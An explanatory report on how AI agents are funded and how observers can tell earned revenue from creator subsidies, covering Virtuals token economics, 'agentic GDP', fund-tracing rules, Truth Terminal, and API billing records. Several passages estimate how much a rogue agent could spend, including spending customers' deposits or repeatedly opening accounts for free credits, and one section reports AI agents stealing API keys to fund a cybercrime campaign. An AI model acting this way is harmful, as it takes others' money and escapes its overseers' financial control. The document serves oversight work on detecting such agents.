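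The documentation of Pear by Virtuals gives an example. A creator who spends 2,000 VIRTUAL (about $3,000 at the time) at launch gets 24.8% of the tokens, and the token then has a market value of 10,600 VIRTUAL, or about $16,000. These figures fit a simple rule:

$$V \times T = \text{constant}$$

Here $V$ is the contract's balance of VIRTUAL and $T$ is the share of tokens still unsold. The contract behaves as if it started with 6,000 VIRTUAL and the whole supply of tokens. After a 1% fee, the creator's purchase raises $V$ to 7,980, so $T$ falls to 6,000/7,980, or 75.2%. The price of the whole supply is now $V/T$, or about 10,600 VIRTUAL.

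Market value is the latest price multiplied by the total supply, including the three-quarters of tokens that nobody has bought. The only money anyone has put in is the creator's 2,000 VIRTUAL, and the agent has received nothing. At the new price, the creator's tokens are nominally worth 2,630 VIRTUAL, but selling them all immediately would return about 1,960 after a second fee.

### Who receives the money

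Later buyers don't pay the agent either. Their money goes into the pool and stays there until someone takes it out by selling tokens. The creator gets a share of the 1% trading fee. Forkast puts that share at 70%, with the rest going to the platform. Blockworks, a crypto data company, gives the same split for graduated tokens but says the platform used to keep all the fees from bonding curves.

At a 70% share of the trading fees, $50,000 of trading a month would bring the creator $350, enough to cover the running costs of the agent in the earlier examples even if it had no customers. Blockworks' *Virtuals*, an older chart description, says the fees on graduated tokens are meant for the agent's upkeep, but the owner receives them and could spend them on something else.

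Virtuals also taxes the first few minutes of trading at very high rates to deter "snipers", bots that buy before anyone else can. Blockworks says this tax pays to buy back and destroy the agent's token, which may support the price but gives the agent no cash. A creator can raise cash by selling part of the team's tokens each time the project reaches a higher valuation, as Decentralised.co explains in an article written with Virtuals. That money comes from investors, so it is weak evidence of demand for the agent's work.

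### What a treasury could sell its tokens for

A treasury is the pool of assets that a project holds for its agent. Suppose a treasury holds 10% of a token with a supply of one billion and a price of one cent. The token's market value is $10 million, so the treasury's 100 million tokens appear to be worth $1 million.

The only place to sell them is a pool containing 5 million tokens and $50,000 in USDC. If the pool follows the same rule as the bonding curve, a sale of $q$ tokens brings in

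$$\text{proceeds} = R \times \frac{q}{Q+q}$$

where $R$ is the money in the pool and $Q$ is the number of tokens in it. Before the trading fee, the treasury would get:

| Tokens sold | Value at the market price | Proceeds | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | $350 | $348 | 1.4% |
| 1 million | $10,000 | $8,333 | 31% |
| 100 million | $1,000,000 | $47,619 | 99.8% |

The treasury can't get more than the $50,000 in the pool, no matter how many tokens it sells, so the whole holding fetches less than 5% of its apparent value.

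An agent that sold only enough tokens to cover a $350 monthly bill would get nearly the full price, and could continue for years if new buyers put as much back into the pool each month. Tokens that would fetch almost nothing in a single sale can therefore still keep a cheap agent running, but they would be much less useful for paying for a thousand new copies at once.

Buyers may not return, though. Decentralised.co says only 1.7% of the tokens launched in 2025 still had active trading after 30 days. Virtuals locks a graduated token's pool so the creator can't withdraw it, but traders can still sell until little money is left. The pools usually hold VIRTUAL, so to get dollars the agent would also have to sell the VIRTUAL it received. That second sale is easier because far more people trade VIRTUAL, but its price moves too.

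### The gap between tokens and treasuries

Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, compared agents' tokens with the assets in their treasuries. They started with about 1,900 AI-tagged crypto projects and classed 1,035 as investment agents, meaning projects that mainly invested or gave investment advice, used blockchain trading or lending services, and advertised their use of AI. They then picked ten for closer study, favouring large projects of different types, so the ten are not a representative sample.

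The price of a token often had little connection with the treasury behind it. The researchers also compiled peak values for ten projects, not all of them the same as the first ten. Five of them show the range:

| Project | Peak market value of its token | Peak value of its treasury | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliza | $2.72 billion | $22.96 million | 118 |
| Vader AI | $142.6 million | $27,470 | 5,200 |
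| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,100 |
| TOPKEK | $2.3 million | $1.45 million | 1.6 |
| kotopia | $1.11 million | $1.07 million | 1.04 |

The two peaks usually came on different days, so the ratios are approximate. Yu and colleagues put Vader AI's ratio above 10,000, but their figures give about 5,200. Even at its peak, Axelrod's treasury was only enough to pay a $350 monthly bill for about six months.

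The treasury values are probably too high as well, because they use market prices. Every treasury's main holdings included at least one token with a market value under $10 million, and Eliza's three largest holdings included its own token. A large holding of such tokens might sell for much less than its value at market prices, as the worked example shows.

#### Gains and losses

Yu and colleagues followed 11 project treasuries on the Solana blockchain and 925,323 wallets that held the projects' tokens. By the end of February 2026, the treasuries had gained a combined $34.3 million, while the token holders had lost a combined $191.7 million.

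Agents did not necessarily have $34.3 million to spend. Eliza's treasury was one of three that the researchers name as profitable, but it held $138,957 on 30 November 2025. Unless the balance recovered sharply over the winter, most of any large gain must have come from tokens that had already left the wallet. The method treats every fall in a balance as a sale at that day's price, so it can't distinguish a transfer to a founder from a profitable trade.

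The holders' loss needs similar caution. Aiccelerate DAO has about 1% of the wallets but accounts for $166 million of the $191.7 million, based on multiplying each project's average result by its number of wallets. One of its wallets shows a loss of $56.7 million, about a fifth of the token's peak market value. Because the method treats every rise in a balance as a purchase, an insider who received free tokens near the peak would appear to have made a large loss. The medians are less sensitive to such cases, and the median holder lost between nothing and $30, depending on the project.

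Most of the money moved between traders. About 28% of wallets made a profit, totaling roughly $2.2 billion, while the rest lost $2.4 billion. The top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) made $1.81 billion. The tokens fell an average of 93% from their highs. Holders' results are a poor guide to how an agent's own investments did. Truth Terminal's holders were up $24.1 million although its treasury had lost money, while Aiccelerate's treasury made money but its holders were down.

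#### Whether an AI was trading

Even when a treasury makes real profits, an AI may not have earned them. Of the ten projects chosen for closer study, three traded with pooled money, two put deposits into services that pay a return, and five gave advice or simulated trades. The researchers could examine public addresses for four of the ten, but couldn't tell whether software or a person had started each trade.

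In interviews, the team behind ElizaOS, the software framework that Eliza uses, said language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that few of its agents had advanced execution abilities and that the successful ones had needed people with trading expertise.

Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, which develops a blockchain. Their employers have little reason to exaggerate results this bad for the industry. These affiliations may matter more for the paper's interpretation, which attributes the results to an immature market rather than a flaw in the platforms' model.

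### What "agentic GDP" counts

Virtuals' $479 million figure measures agentic GDP, not a token's market value. In a press release reprinted in SalesTechStar's *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*, the company defines agentic GDP as the total economic value "created, exchanged, and reinvested by autonomous agents". Sawinyh (2026), in *The AI Agent Economy Onchain*, similarly says it includes services and transactions that agents initiate. Cerebral Valley, introducing an interview with co-founder Jansen Teng, describes it more narrowly as a measure of the revenue agents can create.

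The numbers fit the broad definition of agentic GDP. According to OKX Ventures' *AI Agent Economic Infrastructure Research Report (Part 1)* (2026), a study by a crypto exchange's investment arm, three agents that carry out trades for users account for $407 million of total agentic GDP. The largest, Ethy AI, accounts for $218 million but keeps 0.26% of what it handles. If a user asks Ethy to swap $200 of ether for USDC, agentic GDP rises by about $200 and Ethy earns 52 cents. If the user then swaps it back, agentic GDP rises by another $200. Luna, the AI influencer, keeps nearly everything it handles, so its agentic GDP is close to its revenue.

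National GDP, by contrast, counts a stockbroker's fee but not the value of the shares traded, and it avoids counting the same output twice. Agentic GDP appears to count some money repeatedly. OKX Ventures says agents can spend their earnings on hiring other agents, "compounding" the total. If a customer pays one agent $10, that agent pays a second agent $6, and the second agent pays a third agent $2, the payments add up to $18, but only $10 came from the customer.

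#### From trading volume to job fees

Agents' own revenue was far smaller. BlockEden.xyz (2026), which sells blockchain services to developers, lists $1.16 million of cumulative agent revenue beside the $479 million in March, or about a quarter of 1% of that amount. The platform's 18,000 agents had therefore earned an average of about $64 each since they launched. Ethy alone had earned $559,000 from 1.14 million jobs, according to Print Money Lab's *ACP Agent* (2026), a blog by someone building an agent for the platform. Its average of 49 cents a job would cover two model calls at Stakenborg's central estimate of 22 cents each.

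Later figures are higher. Farrell (2026), in *Virtuals Protocol*, reports about $4.5 million of gross fees by June for jobs on Virtuals' marketplace, of which the platform kept about $452,000. Virtuals paid for that research. *Virtuals Got Robinhood's Traffic and Kept Almost None of It* (2026) also gives about $4.5 million in August, from 2.5 million jobs, and compares it with $15.24 billion of trading in agent tokens. The platform's figures therefore cover very different amounts:

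| What the figure counts | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All trading in agent tokens | $15.24 billion | August 2026 |
| Agentic GDP | $479 million | March 2026 |
| Gross fees for agents' jobs | $4.5 million | June 2026 |
| Agents' revenue | $1.16 million | March 2026 |
| Platform's share of job fees | $452,000 | June 2026 |

Agents receive only part of each job fee. Print Money Lab says the agent gets 80% of each payment, while OKX Ventures says 90%. Blockworks breaks that 90% down further, with 60% of the payment going to the agent's team in cash and 30% to buying back the agent's token.

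The platform earns much more from token trading than from job fees. OKX Ventures reports that daily platform revenue, which came mainly from a tax on token trades, fell from $1.02 million in January 2025 to $35,000 by the end of February. A similar but smaller swing occurred in July 2026, after Virtuals began launching tokens on a new blockchain run by the brokerage Robinhood. Activity there generated $2.31 million of fees in about six weeks, five times the platform's total income from job fees up to June. Weekly fees then fell by more than 90% from their mid-July level. Platform revenue would therefore be a misleading measure of agents' earnings, because it rose and fell sharply while total job fees were about $4.5 million both before and after.

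#### How much came from outside customers

For its *Virtuals ACP Agent Rankings*, RNWY, which runs an index of agents, made an independent count from the marketplace's blockchain records and found 3.23 million jobs by March 2026. BlockEden.xyz's figure for that month is 1.77 million, but it covers only completed jobs, while RNWY counts every job a client created, even if nobody finished or paid for it.

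The records show 27,441 addresses used to hire agents and 2,091 that agents used to take jobs. One of those 2,091 received 1.38 million jobs, more than two-fifths of the total. The data contain 28,724 addresses overall, so about 800 were used for both. RNWY takes the large number of hiring addresses as a sign of strong demand, but one operator could control many of them. The index also doesn't record how much each client paid, so it can't be used to separate outside customers' money from payments among agents.

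If Farrell's total is complete, the $4.5 million is an upper limit on what outside customers paid for jobs by June. That figure would still include any wash trading, and Virtuals has given agents a new reason to attempt it. Its Revenue Network pays up to $1 million a month from platform revenue to agents that sell services. If the payout depends on sales, an agent could buy from itself to increase its share. The rewards are a platform subsidy, and a full month's payout would nearly equal all the revenue agents had earned by March.

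Noda (2026), in *Virtuals Protocol's $479M AGDP*, warns that if the $479 million figure proves not to be credible, it could become crypto's next scandal over inflated figures. Virtuals says the Revenue Network directs money to "actual production output" rather than speculation, and that agents' jobs are transparent and verifiable on the blockchain. Outsiders can use public records to check that a job took place, but the value of a trade is still not the agent's income. The $479 million may well be an accurate measure of how much money agents handled.

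### What an agent could actually spend

An estimate of an agent's spendable wealth should include stablecoins and other assets that the agent controls and can sell quickly, valued at what a sale would fetch. It should subtract debts and any funds that the agent can't use freely.

Suppose the treasury from the earlier example also holds a few other assets:

| Item | Value at market prices | Spendable |
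|---|---|---|
| USDC | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Ether | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The agent's own token, free to sell | $1,000,000 | About $47,000 |
| The agent's own token, locked for a year | $500,000 | $0 |
| Customers' deposits | $20,000 | $0 |
| Escrow for unfinished jobs | $600 | $0 |
| Loan to repay | Not in the wallet | −$1,500 |
| **Total** | **$1,525,600** | **About $50,500** |

Most of the $50,500 depends on finding buyers for the agent's own token. Without that token, the agent has $3,500. A careful estimate would give both figures, since $50,500 would cover a $350 monthly bill for about twelve years, while $3,500 would cover it for ten months. It should also give the date, because a pool with enough funds to buy the tokens in July may be nearly empty by August.

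Control of a wallet is harder to check than the value of its holdings. A person with a copy of the key could take the money, and if large payments need a person's signature, the agent could be unable to spend it. Debts can be just as hard to find, since only loans taken out through a smart contract leave a record on the ledger.

How much a rogue agent could spend also depends on what keeps restricted money out of its reach. A smart contract can prevent the agent from spending locked tokens or escrow, but if the agent holds the only key to a wallet containing customers' deposits, only its obligation to those customers stops it from spending their $20,000. An estimate of the agent's legitimate wealth should exclude these deposits, but an estimate of how much a rogue agent could spend on servers should list them separately as money it could steal.

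## Tracing where an agent's money came from

An agent with $3,500 may have earned it from customers or received it from its creator. The balance looks the same either way, but an agent with customers can earn more when the money runs out. To tell which it is, an observer has to trace each payment back to whoever supplied the money. The observer also has to trace where the customers' money came from, because a creator who wants an agent to look successful can give people money to buy from it.

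### From inflows to categories

The procedure has five steps:

1. List everything that reached the agent's addresses over a fixed period, including tokens, and remove transfers between those addresses.
2. Trace each inflow back through earlier transfers until the trail reaches an exchange, a known party or a dead end.
3. Classify each inflow as a sale, creator subsidy, token trading fees, a loan, a gift, an investment return or unknown.
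4. Trace the money that customers paid with in the same way, starting with the customers who paid most.
5. Add any bills that someone else paid for the agent, since they never appear among its inflows.

Finding the creator's addresses is often the easiest part. The search can start with the owner's address in an agent registry or the address that launched the agent's token. Money from an exchange is harder to trace because an outsider can't tell which customer withdrew it. It could have come from the creator or a stranger, so the inflow belongs under "unknown".

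The observer also has to decide how far back to trace the money. *Tracking Mixed Bitcoins* (2020) notes that a backward trace can continue to the transaction that created the coins, but going that far doesn't show who supports the agent. It is more useful to stop at the last person who was free to spend the money on something else. If the agent's creator pays a designer $1,000 for a logo and she later spends $20 of it on the agent's news summaries, that is an ordinary sale. If the creator had given her $20 on condition that she buy summaries, it would be a subsidy. The ledger can't show the condition, though a customer who receives exactly $20 and spends all of it with the agent a minute later looks suspicious.

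### How to divide mixed money

Often a customer has money from several sources in one wallet. Suppose an empty wallet receives $30 from the agent's creator, then $70 from the customer's employer, and the customer pays the agent $50. How much of the $50 came from the creator depends on the tracing rule:

| Rule | From the creator | From the employer |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | $30 | $20 |
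| Last in, first out | $0 | $50 |
| Proportional shares ("haircut") | $15 | $35 |
| Mark all mixed money ("poison") | $50 | $0 |

First in, first out assumes that the customer spends the oldest money first, and last in, first out assumes that the newest money goes first. The haircut rule treats every dollar in the wallet as 30% the creator's, while the poison rule treats the whole wallet as the creator's once any of the creator's money enters it.

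Investigators developed these methods mainly to follow stolen coins. *Making Bitcoin Legal* takes the first-in, first-out rule from Clayton's case, an 1816 English judgment about a failed bank. The court matched withdrawals from an account to the earliest deposits. Because the court made this rule for bank accounts, the rule also suits Ethereum balances.

Poison gives an impossible answer here because it attributes more than $30 to the creator, who sent only $30 in total. It is also easy to abuse. *Probing the Mystery of Cryptocurrency Theft* (2019) points out that criminals can deliberately contaminate strangers' holdings by sending them tainted coins. Similarly, anyone who sent each customer a cent of the creator's money could make all of an agent's revenue look like subsidy. Haircut avoids this, but its taint also spreads. According to the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, poison blacklists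 millions of addresses after thousands of blocks, while haircut spreads the taint so thinly that it is not very effective either.

First in, first out keeps the amounts intact. *Tendrils of Crime* (2019) shows that it can also be run backwards from a coin to its origin, as is needed to find a backer. But the result depends on the order of deposits. If the employer's $70 had arrived first, an observer using this rule would have traced none of the payment to the creator. A creator who knew which rule an observer used could time transfers to influence the result.

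An observer can avoid choosing a rule by calculating the range that the amounts allow. If a customer received $c$ from the creator and $e$ from elsewhere, and paid the agent $p$ in total, then

$$\max(0,\ p-e) \;\le\; \text{creator's part of } p \;\le\; \min(p,\ c)$$

In the example, the creator's part is between $0 and $30, so external revenue is between $20 and $50. If the agent's costs are $20 or less, or more than $50, the choice of rule doesn't affect whether external revenue covers them.

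When the choice of tracing method matters, the observer should make it before seeing the result. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, a 2024 case in the English High Court, a fraud victim tried to trace his crypto to a wallet at the exchange Bitkub. The judge held that English law allows tracing through mixed funds for some types of claim. According to Stewarts' *High Court confirms viability of tracing and other claims against crypto exchanges*, the court also accepted that claimants could use methods other than first in, first out. The claim still failed because the victim's expert did not apply a clear method. The judge called the expert's evidence "chaotic and, ultimately, contradictory", as Cooley's *D'Aloia v. Persons Unknown & Others* reports.

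Dollars in one balance are interchangeable, so no rule can determine which ones the customer spent. Whether the customer would have paid without the creator's help matters more for an agent's survival. A customer with a steady wage probably would have, while a wallet that has only received money from the creator almost certainly would not.

### A worked ledger

Now suppose tracing has gone perfectly, and an agent's inflows for one month are as follows:

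- $6,000 from its creator
- $2,500 in trading fees from its token
- $1,000 from customers whom the creator funded
- $500 from unrelated customers.

The agent pays $1,200 for compute on the blockchain. Its creator pays another $2,000 for its compute by card, and there are no other running costs. An observer who divided all the money received by the visible compute bill would get a ratio of 8.3. Correcting one item at a time changes the answer a great deal:

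| Correction | Revenue | Compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $1,200 | 8.3 |
| Remove the creator's transfers | $4,000 | $1,200 | 3.3 |
| Remove the customers whom the creator funded | $3,000 | $1,200 | 2.5 |
| Add the compute paid by card | $3,000 | $3,200 | 0.94 |
| Remove the token fees | $500 | $3,200 | 0.16 |

The self-funding ratio is 0.16, or 0.94 if token fees count as revenue. The agent doesn't cover its costs by either measure, but its wallet grows by $8,800 during the month.

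The card payment matters as much as any entry on the ledger. An observer who classified every inflow correctly but didn't know about the card would get 2.5 with token fees included, and would conclude that the agent could easily support itself.

A hidden link between the creator and the customers would also affect the ratio. If the creator had sent the $1,000 through an exchange, the payments would look independent. The ratio would then be 0.47 without token fees and 1.25 with them, even if the observer knew about the card. The observer should treat the source of the $1,000 as unknown and give both a floor and a ceiling for the ratio.

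### Do token fees count as revenue?

The main argument for counting token fees is that an agent can pay for compute with them, just as it can with money earned from news summaries. The fees come from traders, who may have no connection to the creator, and the agent doesn't have to sell its own tokens to get them. Leaving them out could therefore make an agent look dependent on its creator when it isn't.

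The argument against is that traders pay the fee to bet on a price, not for the agent's work, and trading can dry up within weeks, as it did for many of the tokens described earlier. In the worked ledger, the agent has $8,800 left at the end of the month. If the creator stopped all support and the fees continued, the agent would lose $200 a month and could last more than three and a half years. If the fees stopped as well, it would lose $2,700 a month and run out of money in just over three months.

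A creator can also fake token fees by trading the token themselves. If the trading fee is 1% and 70% of it goes to the creator or agent, $2,500 in fee income requires about $357,000 of trades. A creator who made all those trades would pay about $3,570 in fees, of which $2,500 would reach the agent. Disguising a $2,500 subsidy as trading income would therefore cost about $1,070 on top of the subsidy, plus any losses from price changes.

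It seems best to count token fees when estimating whether an agent could have paid last month's bills, provided that the traders are independent and the agent controls the address that receives the fees. Token fees are a poor guide to whether it could pay next year's bills. Publishing the ratios with and without these fees lets readers see how much depends on speculators.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, also known as Terminal of Truths, is an AI agent that posts on the social network X. Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, adapted an open AI model to write its posts. In October 2024, its holding of the joke cryptocurrency GOAT rose above $1 million. The press called it the first AI millionaire, so it is a good test of what tracing can add.

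#### The grant and the gifts

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent the bot about $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July 2024, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Ettinger reports in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* that the bot had asked for funds for a better processor, further training and "financial security", as well as a stipend for its creator. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) describe the money as a grant in *Truth Terminal*, while Yu and colleagues call it a private investment. Either way, it is a subsidy, because it came from a backer and not from a customer.

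Later, in October, an anonymous developer created GOAT, based on a mock religion that the bot kept posting about. Other users then sent tokens to the bot's wallet on the Solana blockchain. The blockchain analytics firm Arkham valued the wallet at about $656,000 on 15 October, including 1.93 million GOAT worth $635,000 (*Terminal Of Truths*, 2024). Five days later, GOAT reached 52 cents and the holding passed $1 million, according to Lazar's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (2024).

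The bot then made a spelling mistake. Traders took it as a sign that a human was writing the posts, and GOAT fell to 21 cents the next day, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. At that price the same 1.93 million tokens were worth about $405,000.

People also sent other tokens. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* counted more than 300 kinds and compared the wallet to a billboard, since anyone who looked it up would see the coins' names. One gift, of a token called SCOOP, was nominally worth over $7 million in the morning and $4.4 million later that day.

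These gifts are hard to classify. Most senders probably hoped that the bot would mention their coin, which makes the tokens a little like advertising revenue, but nobody had agreed on a price. Much of the tokens' value also came from price increases after the bot received them. Blockworks reports that GOAT rose sixteenfold in less than two weeks. If the bot received its GOAT before that rise, about 94% of the tokens' later value came from the price increase rather than the gift.

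#### Who held the keys

The bot did not control its money. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that the bot made up a Bitcoin address when Andreessen asked where to send the grant, and that Ayrey then created a real wallet. The Defiant reports that Ayrey said in October that he controlled the agent's wallet, and Lazar writes that the bot "can only act through Ayrey". Ayrey also influenced what the bot posted. In his interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described choosing among branches of the model's output.

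After the grant arrived, whoever controlled the Bitcoin wallet moved most of the money through a series of other wallets, according to Ettinger. MDZ reports that the bot's first purchase was a $1,000 payment to Ayrey for access to an image generator. The ledger would show the same transfer whether Ayrey spent the money on the image service, which would make it a running cost, or kept it, which would mean the agent was paying its creator.

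In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the bot's wallet assets and intellectual property, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). CryptoRank's *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* says that a review had found him legally responsible for the wallet, and that the foundation could hire staff and buy GPUs. The bot's holdings of Fartcoin, another joke coin, were sold privately. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that Ayrey said the sale depended on the tokens being "held responsibly". People were therefore still making the important decisions about the money.

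Yu and colleagues list $17,485 of assets for Truth Terminal on 30 November 2025. That figure doesn't show how much of the earlier fortune was sold or moved elsewhere and how much was lost when prices fell. They also rate the project's trades as only partly observable, because they found descriptions of the trades but no blockchain addresses to confirm them with.

Based on these records, if only sales of work count, Truth Terminal's self-funding ratio was zero in the week its holdings passed $1 million. The gifts could have paid for a lot of compute, but only if Ayrey had agreed to spend them that way.

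### Hard cases

Some inflows don't fit neatly into subsidy or revenue. The examples below use the running costs of $350 a month from earlier sections.

A $2,000 loan would pay an agent's bills for nearly six months, but it isn't revenue because the agent has to pay it back. The interest is a running cost, while repaying the $2,000 only cancels the debt. If the agent's creator lends the money and never asks for it back, the loan is really a subsidy. Without a written contract or a lending program on the blockchain, an observer may not recognise a loan until repayments start.

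Donations from admirers count as external revenue if the donors are independent, but they should be listed separately because donors can lose interest sooner than customers who need a service. The number of donors also matters. Suppose an agent receives $400 a month in donations, a ratio of 1.14. If one person gives $300 of that, the ratio falls to 0.29 when that person stops donating. Such a large donor is better described as a backer, and the $300 as a subsidy.

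Free API credits never reach the wallet, so they can make an agent look much healthier than it is. An agent with $100 of revenue and $300 of free credits might pay only $50 of its costs itself, giving it a revenue-to-cost ratio of 2. At full price, the ratio is 0.29, which shows how the agent would fare once the credits expired. The ratio based on cash costs may still be useful for judging how long a rogue agent could last, especially if it can keep opening new accounts to get more credits.

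Investment gains are harder to classify. Suppose a creator gives an agent $84,000, which it lends out at 5% a year. The interest is $350 a month, enough to pay its bills indefinitely without any customers. The $84,000 is a subsidy, but the interest comes from outside borrowers, and if the agent holds the only key to the funds, the creator can't cut off the interest by withdrawing support. The interest should therefore count when assessing whether the agent can keep running. It doesn't show that the agent could support copies of itself, because each copy would need another $84,000 to run the same way. A rise in an asset's price counts as income only when the agent sells the asset.

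The last case is a creator who stops paying once the agent becomes profitable. Suppose an agent earns $100 a month for six months while its creator covers the rest of its costs, then $400 a month for the next six without any help. Its self-funding ratio is 0.71 for the year but 1.14 for the second half. The second figure better indicates whether the agent can continue, because the creator has already covered the early losses. The observer should still trace the new customers' money, since the creator may now be funding the agent through them.

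## What API bills and marketplace records add

In the worked ledger, the agent's creator paid $2,000 of its compute bill by card. That payment isn't on any blockchain, but the compute provider has a record of it. Companies that deal with agents also have other information missing from the ledger, such as how much computing an agent used, who opened the account and which customers got a refund, but they publish very little of it.

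| Who holds the records | What they contain | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Tokens used, price, account holder, payment method | List prices and some reports on misuse |
| API reseller | Each customer's usage and payments, sometimes also the prompts | Advertised prices |
| Cloud host | Servers rented, hours, account holder, payment method | List prices |
| Crypto marketplace for agents | Services, prices, sellers' payout addresses | The catalogue, and sometimes call counts or settled sales |
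| Freelance platform | Orders, deliveries, refunds, payouts, sellers' identities | Profiles and reviews |

### What a provider's bill contains

Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes a tool that business customers use to track their spending. They can count tokens by model and by API key, the secret code that identifies an account on each call, in intervals as short as one minute. Costs are available only by the day, according to Anthropic's *Get Cost Report*, which documents an older version of the tool. The sample record in Anthropic's *Cost Report* includes an amount, a currency, a model and a workspace, but no payment reference. A customer's report can therefore show what an agent cost to run, but not which card or wallet was charged.

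The owner of a legitimate agent could publish these reports. Anyone else usually needs the owner's consent or a legal order to get them. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets investigators use a subpoena to get basic account records, including how a customer pays, but they generally need a warrant for the content of messages. Congress passed the act in 1986, and it is less clear how it applies to AI providers than to email companies. European data protection law requires a legal basis for releasing information that identifies a person, and companies often promise their customers confidentiality.

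When someone steals an API key, the account holder is the victim and has good reason to share the account's records with investigators. Much of the public evidence about hidden AI usage therefore comes from thefts.

### Evidence from stolen keys

Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two thefts of API keys that the security firm Wiz traced. In both, someone tested the stolen key within 30 minutes with one call from a home internet address. The first key then received 14 to 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when about 800,000 calls arrived in 30 hours. Calls to the second key resumed after a week and reached 1.7 million in 13 hours. Wiz found that the same version of the same program had checked both keys. Usage logs can therefore link accounts much as funding records link wallets.

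The number of calls is a poor guide to their cost. Wiz estimated that the two thefts cost over $100,000 at list prices, or roughly 6 cents per successful call. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports a case from Google's researchers in which just over 500,000 calls cost the victim nearly $1 million, or almost $2 each. At these rates, an agent's 1,000 calls could cost about $60 or nearly $2,000.

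An agent may also pay much less than the list price. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a reseller that takes crypto and charges 5% to 15% of Anthropic's prices by pooling accounts that have free credits. Those rates would reduce the $300 compute bill from earlier sections to between $15 and $45. An agent with $400 of revenue and $50 of other costs would then have a self-funding ratio between 4.2 and 6.2, instead of 1.14. The discount would last only as long as the reseller could find new accounts.

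Anthropic's records wouldn't show which of the reseller's customers made a call. The reseller forwards every prompt, so it may know which customer made the call, but it may not know that customer's identity. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes resellers that sell credits to anonymous customers. The resellers' software keeps its own billing records while it switches between many real accounts. If customers pay in crypto, the reseller's address could still help an investigator, because the ledger would list the wallets that paid it.

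Stolen API keys have also kept AI agents running. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports Amazon's account of a campaign that began on 3 October and lasted about a month. The agents searched for exposed AI applications, extracted their keys and added the ones that worked to a shared pool. They then used those keys to make the model calls needed to find more. People chose the targets, so these weren't rogue agents. Amazon discovered the campaign because the agents sent requests containing their working notes to decoy servers. Each victim's bill would have shown only a small part of the operation.

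### Joining a bill to a wallet

Suppose an investigator has a cloud host's record of a $47.83 payment at 14:02 and wants to know which wallet sent it. The host accepts USDC through a payment processor, and the investigator knows the processor's address. If the record includes the transaction hash, which identifies a transaction on the ledger, or a payment address that the processor created for this one invoice, she can look the payment up directly. Otherwise, she has to search the transfers to the processor's address for one with the right time and amount.

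If $n$ unrelated payments reached the processor at around that time, and each has an independent probability $q$ of being for the same amount, then

$$P(\text{at least one false match}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With invented figures for a busy processor, the result depends mostly on the amount:

| Payment | Time window | Unrelated payments | Chance that each has the same amount | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
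| $50.00 | Ten minutes | 200 | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| $50.00 | One minute | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| $47.83 | Ten minutes | 200 | 0.01% | 2% |

Customers who buy prepaid credit often choose round amounts, so their payments are hard to match. If an investigator checks 1,000 bills, each with a 2% chance of a false match, about 20 would have one. If the customer paid by card, any match on the ledger is wrong. A second match with the same wallet a month later would be much stronger evidence, unless the wallet belongs to another customer who pays for the same subscription on the same day each month.

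The payment may also differ from the cost of the agent's usage. A customer can pay in advance, receive a discount or settle a month's usage at once. Dune describes one type of agent payment in which software meters usage off the blockchain between settlements, so a single transfer can cover many calls.

A provider could instead match the timing of API calls to payments into the agent's wallet, which would work even if the agent's owner paid the bill by card. Suppose an agent starts work as soon as it is paid, calling the model within a minute of each customer's payment. An unrelated API key that is active in a random 10% of minutes has a one in ten billion chance of matching ten payments in a row, so even a search through a million such keys would probably find no false match. But a key that is active in 95% of minutes would match all ten payments about 60% of the time. These figures also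 understate the chance of a false match, because sales and unrelated API use both tend to rise during office hours.

### What marketplaces know about revenue

A freelance platform's records can show which transactions make up a payout. Suppose an agent completes ten orders at $40 each, one customer gets a refund, and the platform keeps 10% of the rest. The agent receives a single payment of $324. That payment shows only one payer, the platform, but the platform's records list all ten orders and the refund. They may also show that four of the buyers used the same card, which could reveal that the agent's creator was buying from it.

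Platforms have privacy obligations to buyers and sellers, so outsiders rarely see these records. Tax authorities see some of them. EU rules, for instance, require many online platforms to report their sellers' earnings, but the report would identify the person or company behind the account, not the agent.

Crypto marketplaces publish more but may know less about their users. Circle, which issues USDC, runs a marketplace where anyone can search more than 600 services and their prices. Buyers don't need an account, so Circle may know little about them beyond their wallets.

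#### AgentMarketIndex

AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* estimates sales across a much larger catalogue. On 2 December 2026, the catalogue listed 209,021 services, of which 96,056 had measured usage. Those 96,056 services had received 3.15 million calls in 30 days, worth $74,931, or 78 cents per service.

The index calculates that total by multiplying each service's calls by its published price. According to the index, the result is not settled revenue. The call counts come from the providers' own systems, so a free trial, a failed request or a provider's test of its own service could add to the total without anyone paying.

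Three services account for about 75% of the value, and the rest average 19 cents each. One of the three, called Purchase, has a list price of $5 per call, so its 2,544 calls contribute $12,720. If its customers paid 50 cents per call instead, the index's total would be about $11,400 too high.

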